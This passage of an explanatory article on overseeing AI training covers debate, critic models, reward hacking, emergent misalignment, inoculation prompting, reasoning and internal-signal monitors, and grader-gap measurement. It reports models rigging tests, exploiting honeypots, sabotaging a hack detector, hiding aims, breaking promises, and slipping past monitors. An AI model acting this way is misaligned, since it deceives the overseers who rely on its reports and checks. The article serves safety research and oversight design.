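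Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a story that the judges had not. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. The advantage is less clear when the judge lacks skill and not just information. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. On tasks such as mathematics, however, the results were mixed when debate was compared with having the judge answer alone.

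A dishonest debater can also build an argument so tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot point to the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proves that different debate rules remove this advantage under certain assumptions about the problem. The proof does not cover judges with exploitable habits. The stock response that Liu, Yu and colleagues found suggests that this gap matters, because systems that train to win debates would also be training against their judge.

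In a simpler arrangement, one model does the work, another writes a critique pointing out possible errors, and a person decides. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The critic also reported errors that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

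False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose that 10 programs in 100 have a serious fault, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. A model that criticises its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of self-improving AI that self-correction can make answers worse, and that revision helps when something identifies the errors reliably.

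The third approach is to train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will learn the task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. This can work because the strong model may already be capable of the task, so the labels mainly have to show which task people mean. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) measured what share of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on perfect labels this method closes. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 80% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on perfect ones, the method has closed two thirds of the gap.

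"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a term added to the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it reached roughly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. Researchers have since set AI agents to work on improving the method.

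The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers already knew the answers to the questions, so they could tell when the student had outperformed its supervisor. When nobody can check the work, a student that has learned the truth may look the same as one that has learned what its supervisor tends to believe. The supervisor's random errors largely average out over many labels, but a capable student can learn its consistent errors.

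### Easy to check or broad enough to matter

An overseer can usually verify that an automatic test works, but the test may cover only a small part of what people want. Human judgement, AI judges and scoring guides cover more, but each gives the policy more ways to earn reward without doing good work. For a coding assistant, tests can show whether a program runs, but assessing whether it is secure, readable and what the customer needed requires judgements that a policy can learn to exploit.

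Combining sources of feedback helps somewhat. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides, reports that using automatic tests for closed problems and guides for open questions worked better than using either alone. *DeepSeek-R1* also varied the timing. Its second round of reinforcement learning used test-based rewards throughout but added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led the model to exploit them. This gave the broad but fragile preference-based rewards a chance to shape the model's manner, while leaving the model little time to find their weaknesses.

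Keeping one grader out of the training is also worthwhile. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple arrangement in which a stronger judge from a different model family re-marks the policy's answers every 20 steps. A widening gap between the two judges' marks shows that the policy is adapting to the training judge's preferences. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so some of the checking has to be done by people or against facts about the world. If an overseer cannot get a trustworthy second opinion, the remaining safeguard is to train less and stop while the reward is still rising.

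## Finding and closing the gaps between the reward and the task

Reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, is different from honest error. Suppose a company asks a coding model to repair a program that sorts invoices by date, and the grader runs ten tests. If the model alters the tests so that they always pass, it has hacked the reward, because it would have earned full marks whether or not the program worked. Writing a real sorting routine that mishandles leap years is an honest error, even if no test involves a leap year and the model earns full marks.

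Overoptimisation is a pattern across a whole training run. Repeated reward hacking can cause it, but so can a gradual drift toward longer or more confident answers, even when no single answer is a hack. An overseer can sometimes find a reward hack by reading a single attempt, but needs measurements over time to find overoptimisation.

Some cases are hard to classify. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, counted this as reward hacking because the habit had probably come from training. It did not count another task, in which models often used forbidden operations, because the models might have forgotten the rule.

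### From a boat race to coding agents

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gave points for items collected along the course. The program learned to drive in circles collecting the same items and never finished the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists this among several early cases, including one in which a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that the human judge believed the claw had grabbed it.

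The boat program knew nothing about races, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong. METR argues that language models are different. After OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had planned a hack on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

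METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a large set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on AI research tasks. On one research task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. The research tasks let the model see the whole scoring program, which may have made exploits easier to find, but they were also harder and used different software around the model. METR knew of only one comparable case among people who tried its tasks, even though they were paid more for higher scores.

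Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. The model planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended, 80% when told not to cheat, and 70% when told not to reward hack. The drop from 80% to 70% is only two runs.

### Measured rates in 2026

Researchers now build tasks that make hacking easier to recognise. ImpossibleBench takes ordinary programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the instructions. An honest solution fails these tests, so a pass shows that the model hacked or wrote special cases for them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses ImpossibleBench to test small models. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for impossible coding problems with and without an instruction not to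 hack.

Another kind of test plants a forbidden shortcut, called a honeypot. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and placed a second copy of each answer in surrounding systems that the model was not supposed to attack. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a different honeypot and measured the effect of adding one sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

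| Model | Task | Share of attempts with a hack | With an added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks | About 80% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% (told not to hack) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% (told not to hack) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardest cybersecurity problems, with honeypot | 55.4% | – |
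| GPT-6 Astra | Hardest cybersecurity problems, with honeypot | 0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Honeypot task | 57% | 53% (told it is a test) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Honeypot task | 34% | 7% (told it is a test) |

The MirrorCode figure is from METR, as reported in Rogero's overview. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the testers chose tasks likely to lead models to cheat. OpenAI also ran the honeypot test at maximum reasoning effort and without the safeguards it uses in its products. Rates from different tests cannot be compared.

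The zero for GPT-6 Astra is encouraging, especially because OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test. But OpenAI warns that two planted services give only limited evidence about other situations. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the same model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so its behavior on real systems might differ.

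The results for Fable 5.2 point to a further problem. A model that cheats less when told it is being tested will look more honest than it is in a test it recognises. The measurement covers one environment and one sentence, and peralice calls the work tentative. While checking attempts that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice first suspected that the grader was faulty because the model's explanations sounded honest, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

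Hacking also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three measurements robust. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

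The behavior seems to be more common on difficult tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen programming problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover an answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and some tried more specialised methods after simpler ones failed. Gui attributes this to training in environments where the answers did leak. Such leaks can inflate results considerably. Rogero reports that when the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

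### Anthropic's study of wider misbehavior

A model that cheats on coding tests produces bad programs, and training it to cheat might also change how it behaves in other situations. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). "Misalignment" means behavior or aims that conflict with what developers intend, and it is "emergent" if it appears without anyone training for it directly.

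The researchers began with a model that had been trained on text but not yet trained to be an assistant. They taught it about several exploits that made coding tests report success without a working solution, either by describing the exploits in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them, such as invented articles and blog posts. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they had selected because the exploits worked there.

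At about the time the model learned to hack, its results worsened on six tests of other misbehavior, such as deceiving developers, cooperating with malicious people, disabling monitoring and sabotaging safety research. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a safe-sounding answer, compared with under 1% for a model that had not learned to hack. When they asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were on average 65% as effective as the comparison model's.

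Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This may be the study's most worrying result for overseers, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought it was fixed.

Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied so that it covered more than chats, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The third remedy cut the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts.

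The study shows that reward hacking can lead to serious misbehavior, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the exploits and picked environments where those exploits worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, even though it also included an instruction not to use them. Wider misbehavior was much less consistent. Its average over six tests was 6.4% in the most misaligned run with a prompt alone and 12.8% in the most misaligned run with documents alone.

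Misbehavior varied widely between tests. In the run that averaged 12.8%, the model misbehaved in 65% of trials of a test that gave it the chance to frame a colleague, but averaged only 2.4% across the other five tests. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misbehavior before any reinforcement learning, an effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Some of the misbehavior that appears to result from hacking may therefore come from training on documents about it.

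*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), another replication, found that hacking did increase misalignment when no remedy was in place. But training open models on varied exploitable tasks, without any planted documents, has made them hack often with almost no wider misbehavior. The effect is real but seems to depend on the model, the text about hacking in its training data, and how it was trained.

### Telling the model that an exploit is permitted

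Researchers call the third remedy inoculation prompting. Permitting a behavior can limit the harm it does, plausibly because updates strengthen whatever preceded the reward. Suppose the prompt asks for an honest solution, and the model exploits the tests and earns a 1. The update makes the exploit more likely, and it may also strengthen whatever led the model to ignore its instructions. In the text the model learned from, people who knowingly cheat often also lie and hide the evidence, so the update may make those behaviors more likely too.

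If developers state in the prompt that exploits are allowed in this environment, the model no longer disobeys by using one. The training update still strengthens the exploit, but it is less likely to strengthen dishonesty in general. After training, developers leave the permission out and hope the model will follow its ordinary instructions.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. If the explanation fully accounted for the wider damage, strictly forbidding exploits during training should make that damage worse, but researchers who tried this with an open model found no such effect. *Shallow Beliefs* confirmed that permission reduces misalignment, whether the model learned about the exploits from its prompt or from documents. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that the low rates of misbehavior and wide margins of error in their AISI experiments made it hard to draw conclusions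 about the method.

Critics' most obvious objection is that the model still learns to hack and may continue after the permission is gone. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* points out that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with inoculation prompts, still hacks impossible tasks and sometimes possible ones. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also expects the method's effect to fade, because the prompt always recommends hacking and a model that hacks without reading it earns the same reward with less computation. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that more passes through the training data weakened the effect in some cases.

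Another objection is that the remedy may hide bad behavior instead of removing it. The model may learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the one used in training, and so pass tests that are worded differently. An overseer should test the finished model with prompts close to the training prompts as well as ordinary ones. Permission also works best when developers know what to permit, which is hard if they have not yet found the exploit.

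The written principles Anthropic trains its models on include a similar permission. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a passage that allows unintended strategies in faulty training environments, and reports that Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other model to edit this passage. If the method depends on the model treating hacks as legitimate, a model that disagrees with the permission might get less protection from it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

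### Redwood's proposal for a harmless motive

Redwood proposes that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers give the model a motive for reward hacking that does little harm, so that training strengthens this motive instead of a more dangerous one. Redwood calls it a "spillway" motivation, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. It is a form of reward-seeking in which the model wants to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers say apply.

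Redwood compares this to a student who wants good grades. In training, the model may hack a faulty test because it wants the score. Once it is deployed, developers tell it that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. If it believes them, it gains nothing by hacking and acts on its other motives. For this to work, the model must want something that developers can easily provide, believe their promises, and keep the same motive over time. Because many tests involve deceiving the model about its situation, Redwood suggests making the promises credible by reserving part of the prompt for statements that are always true.

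Developers could use the two methods together. An inoculation prompt has to influence the model each time it hacks, while a spillway motive is meant to be in place before the first hack. A model with a spillway motive might also admit to wanting a high score when asked, which would help developers find faulty environments.

Redwood lists serious drawbacks. The motive could make hacking start earlier and happen more often. It could also displace the good motives that are supposed to take over once the model is in use. The model might put less effort into its work once it believes its score is guaranteed. Promising a maximum score also would not stop hacking that has become habitual, because the model would not be doing it to get a score.

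Redwood published the proposal without test results. *Shallow Beliefs* offers some indirect evidence because it tested synthetic documents, one of the methods Redwood suggests for instilling the motive. Documents meant to break the link between hacking and misbehavior appeared to change the model's beliefs but did not prevent misalignment. Documents that taught an entirely new association did affect what the model learned later. Instilling a spillway motive requires some breaking of existing associations and some teaching of new ones, so its prospects remain uncertain.

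### Reviewing, testing and repairing an environment

Permission and spillway motives limit the damage from exploits developers have missed. Removing exploits is better where possible, and that work starts before training. Developers can list everything the model can read, change or contact in an environment, then check whether any of it contains the answer or affects the score. METR's results for o3 suggest keeping the scoring program out of the model's view.

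Developers also need to test the grader. A known good solution should pass, and an empty or deliberately wrong one should fail. They can let a model attempt an impossible version of the task, since a pass would reveal an exploit or special-casing. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, a checker vulnerable to each kind, and one secure checker. Developers could use such a set to see which known exploits work against a new grader.

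Next, the developers keep some tests hidden from the learner. These should run on a separate system after the attempt ends. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite, so hiding the tests isn't enough if the model gets detailed feedback during the attempt. The hidden tests' results, like a second judge's scores, should stay out of the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models on scores from an exploitable checker and used a strict checker only for auditing.

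During training, someone should read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, because successful hacks get high scores. METR looked for unusually high scores on its research tasks, then read every o3 run on the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks. This turned up many more hacks, since a lot of them had failed and so hadn't scored high. When the grader gives only a pass or a fail, no score stands out as unusually high. For such tasks, METR used a second model to flag suspicious runs and had people check them.

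Using two methods also helps to estimate how much both have missed. On a set of runs by an older Claude model, METR's flagging model found four hacks and the search for high scores found three, two of which were the same. That makes five different hacks. If the methods work independently, a formula that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total:

estimated total = found by first method × found by second method / found by both = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

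About one hack probably went undetected by both methods. This estimate rests on very small numbers, and it is too low if both methods tend to catch the same obvious cases, but it is a useful reminder that the methods may not find every hack.

Once developers find an exploit, they can either punish it or repair the grader. METR recommends repairing the grader. Punishing the hacks a monitor catches also rewards the ones it misses, which may teach the model to hack more subtly. After the repair, developers can regrade the saved attempts to confirm that the exploit now fails and honest solutions still pass.

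The last step is to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the exploit. Repairing the grader stops future rewards for the hack but leaves the habit that earlier rewards created, and the model may look for another exploit. According to Rogero, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that models in training had taken control of an internal software system. The company removed their access and patched the weaknesses but continued the training. Within days the models found another way to use the same system. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint might not have prevented this, but it would at least have removed the effects of two months of rewards for such behavior.

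### A worked example: 90% visible, 60% hidden

Suppose a coding model attempts 200 tasks and passes the visible tests on 180 of them (90%). It passes the hidden tests on 120 (60%), all of which are among the 180. The gap is 60 tasks, or 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 20 tasks and the same percentages, the margin would be about 20 points, and the developers would need more data before drawing conclusions.

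The gap could have several causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests are faulty, or require something the task never mentioned | Run known good solutions on them | The good solutions fail too |
| Hidden tests are harder | Reassign tests to the two sets at random and run the model again | The gap shrinks |
| The model interferes with the checker | Run the same programs on the same visible tests in a secure checker | Fewer programs pass |
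| The model writes special cases for the visible tests | Change the inputs without changing the task, and read the code | Programs fail, and the code lists particular inputs |
| The model makes honest errors | Read the code | A general method fails on unusual inputs |

Suppose the secure checker passes only 160 of the 180 programs. The tests have not changed, so the other 20 programs must have interfered with the original checker. That leaves 40 tasks to explain. Known good solutions fail the hidden tests on 15 of these, and the model's programs pass once the developers correct those tests. The developers read the last 25 programs and find that 10 list the expected answers and 15 contain honest errors.

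The model therefore hacked 30 tasks, or one in six of its rewarded attempts. It actually solved 135 tasks, or 67.5%, so both original figures were wrong. The remedy for the 15 honest errors is more varied visible tests, but the 30 hacks require repairing the grader and returning to an earlier checkpoint.

The developers choose the checkpoint by running saved attempts through the same checks. If they find no hacks at step 200, two at step 300 and 30 at step 400, they should go back to step 200, because the exploit had already earned rewards by step 300. They should also keep checking when the visible and hidden scores agree, since an exploit that makes the program running both sets of tests report false passes would leave no gap between the scores.

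## Watching the training run and testing what the model is pursuing

Besides comparing visible and hidden test scores, an overseer can monitor a training run by tracking the reward, the policy's drift from the starting model, samples of its behavior, its written reasoning, and the activity inside its network.

| Signal | What a warning looks like | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A sudden jump, or a steady climb while other measures of quality stand still | Any fault that the grader also has |
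| Hidden-test scores | A widening gap between visible and hidden scores | Exploits that fool both sets of tests |
| Drift from the starting model | A sharp rise with no gain on the hidden tests | Harmful behavior that is still rare |
| Samples of behavior | New habits, such as opening grading files or writing much longer answers | Anything too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Written reasoning | Guesses about what the grader checks, or plans to hide something | Motives that the model doesn't write down |
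| Internal signals | More frequent signs that the model is representing its grader, or an intention to deceive | Anything the detector was not built to find |

The reward is the easiest signal to follow, but it can rise while behavior changes in quite different ways. *SciLENS* (2026) describes an agent that searches and summarises scientific literature. Over 1,200 training steps, its reward climbed steadily and levelled off near 80. Meanwhile, its tool use started at about 48 calls per task, dipped, rose as the agent explored more, and finally fell again. The developers interpreted the final fall as a gain in efficiency, and they may well be right. But an agent that had learned to skip checks its grader never noticed could produce similar curves, so someone has to read the agent's attempts to tell which happened.

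When reward suddenly rises, it is a good time to read the model's transcripts. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning brings rapid gains when it teaches a model which of its existing ways of reasoning to use on each problem. Improving the reasoning itself is a separate process, and in some of the experiments it happened only when the training problems were hard. A model that switches to an exploit it already knows could show a similarly rapid gain.

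Drift is a poor guide to rare behavior because it is an average. If a hack becomes 100 times as common, going from one attempt in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the divergence rises by only about 0.004 nats. Random sampling can also miss rare behavior. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, a reviewer must read about 300 random attempts if it occurs in 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. Large training runs produce millions of attempts, so developers use AI models to do most of the reading.

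### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's actions, reasoning or internal signals and flags problems. Reading the reasoning helps because the same action can have an innocent or a bad purpose. For example, a coding model may open a test file to check what format its output should take, or to copy the expected answers.

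In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using GPT-4o to check a stronger reasoning model for reward hacking on coding tasks. The stronger model's reasoning often contained an explicit plan to hack, and monitoring worked far better when GPT-4o could read that reasoning than when it saw only the actions. This is encouraging because overseers will often have to rely on a monitor weaker than the model it watches. However, penalising a model for bad thoughts can make its reasoning less informative.

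Later that year, Guan and colleagues compared a range of models in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They found most leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not materially reduced what monitors could detect.

More recent evidence shows that models can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on tests designed to bring out such beliefs. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of these cases. Even when a model writes about its grader, the reasoning often doesn't lead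 clearly to the final action.

Internal signals can fill part of this gap. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes, which are simple formulas for detecting one property from the numbers inside a network. The probes showed that the model represented easily hacked environments differently from secure ones, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell and its behavior changed, though Anthropic described the changes as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage. A model can be aware of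 its grader without trying to please it, so these signals justify further investigation but do not establish a motive.

### The review load for a million episodes

A monitor of a training run has the same problem with false alarms as a code critic, but on a much larger scale. Suppose a run contains one million episodes, each a complete attempt at a task, and 0.1% of them are bad. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of the bad episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

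| | Bad episodes | Other episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, about 9%, are real. At five minutes each, checking all the alerts would take one person about 23 working weeks. Raising the share of bad episodes caught from 95% to 100% would hardly change either figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 1,949 alerts, of which almost half would be real.

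A second monitor could recheck the alerts. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 900 real alerts and 100 false ones, but discard about 48 real ones. Two monitors built from similar models probably share many mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

Reviewers should be able to discover a common exploit by reading a random sample of 200 alerts, which would contain about 17 real ones and take about 17 hours to read. The sample might miss an exploit that the model used only a few times.

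Finding out how many bad episodes the monitor misses is harder. Only 50 remain among the 989,060 unflagged episodes, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any. Overseers can instead add known bad episodes to the monitor's workload. If the monitor catches 190 of 200, its estimated catch rate is 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. This estimate will be too high if the planted episodes are easier to recognise than real ones.

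### Good behavior with the wrong motive

Even perfect monitoring of a model's behavior would not be enough, because a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In a well-known experiment, an agent earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. You couldn't tell this from its training score, because running right always led it to the coin.

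A language model can likewise learn to do what its grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of their study, describes a user asking a late checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

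Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that the boat-racing program that drove in circles was hacking its reward but had no concept of a grader to please. Conversely, a coding model might consider faking its test results, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behavior is exactly what the developers wanted.

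The coding model's good behavior depends on its belief that a grader would catch bad behavior. If it believed that nobody was checking, or that the grader preferred faked results, it might behave differently. Punishing it for bad behavior may not help, since the punishment could change its beliefs about what graders reward without changing its aim of pleasing them. High scores on safety tests are also less reassuring, because a model with this aim would try to do well on them. Højmark and colleagues include in this group models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to their weights. The two kinds behave alike while a grader is present, so the study's measurement cannot distinguish them.

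### Two copies with opposite beliefs

An experimenter can test whether a model follows its grader or its developers by making the two disagree. Stating the disagreement in a prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer the testers seem to want. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through training, in a study published in July 2026 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception.

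The researchers used an AI model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim as true. They then trained a copy of the model being tested on the documents. One set might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and company leaders who prefer single ones. A second copy trained on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the leaders. The documents never described how AI models behaved, because a model might simply imitate behavior it read about.

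The test works only if the parties disagree. In early trials, the researchers taught models about one party's preference at a time, and the models assumed that other parties shared it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European Union law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, if a model learns only that its grader likes double quotation marks and starts using them, it may be trying to please users because it assumes they like them too.

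The main measure is the grader gap. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, it is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the opposite − rate of f when the preferences are reversed

Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%. The grader gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies used them in 80% of their programs, the gap would be zero, because neither party's preference would be affecting the model's habit. If the first copy's rate were 50% and the second's 80%, the gap would be −30 points, and the model would be favouring the other party's preference.

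Percentage points understate the effect when a model already uses a feature almost all the time, so the researchers also used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the rate of f to the rate of its opposite. Rates of 80% and 50% are 30 points apart. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the log-odds gap is log 4 − log 1, or 1.39. Rates of 98% and 90% are only 8 points apart, but their odds are 49 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the log-odds gap is larger, at 1.69.

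### The trend across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer: quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders, and a fictional EU law that they expected to matter little. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

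On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, leaders or EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is the best evidence that the change was specific to the grader, because if the model had generally become readier to follow whatever it had read, the other gaps should have widened too. The grader's gap grew clearly on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but the growth was weaker and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

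The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and completing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The rates below are how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
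| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as having the opposite preference to the grader's. So the late checkpoint usually broke its promise even though it had learned that the company's leaders wanted honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

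The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that they made it dishonest. Believing that its grader rewarded honesty lowered that rate. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints think of it more often, which would affect each copy's rate more than the difference between the two copies.

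### Whether the grader gap measures a motive

To check the method on models whose aims they already knew, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python problems, every version had a gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on one coding feature.

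On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader, and they note that the gaps did move toward users. The explanation is reasonable, but it shows that the size and direction of a single gap can mislead, and that comparing a model before and after training is safer.

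Two models from Redwood Research provided an independent test. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to hack the reward by altering the test files. On short Python problems, the trained gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points for one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had already reported that this model absorbed the training less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so the increase suggests that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader, not just one trick.

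The method might therefore give early warning of reward hacking if overseers ran it on checkpoints during training, although nobody has yet shown that it can. Running a full set of 36 copies for each checkpoint is expensive, so an overseer could start with the grader, the developers and one coding feature, which takes only two copies, and run more if the gap grows.

A small gap would not show that a model isn't reward-seeking. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero may mean only that the model didn't apply what it had read. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), the first attempt to repeat the result elsewhere, tested the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks and found no such effect. Olmo may not have become reward-seeking, or the documents may have worked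 less well on it. Either way, the evidence for a rising trend comes from one training run of one model.

The tests also used mostly short programming tasks, while the most serious risks involve long projects. More capable models may notice that someone has implanted a belief, and this test would then have the same weakness as a prompt.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Trying to please the grader works in almost any environment, whereas a habit such as checking for empty lists helps only in some. *Physics of RL*, a post describing a simplified mathematical model, uses this difference to predict when reward-seeking will spread. The toy model divides attempts into those in which the system reasons about reward and acts on it, and those in which it relies on a "local" skill suited to the environment. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, then:

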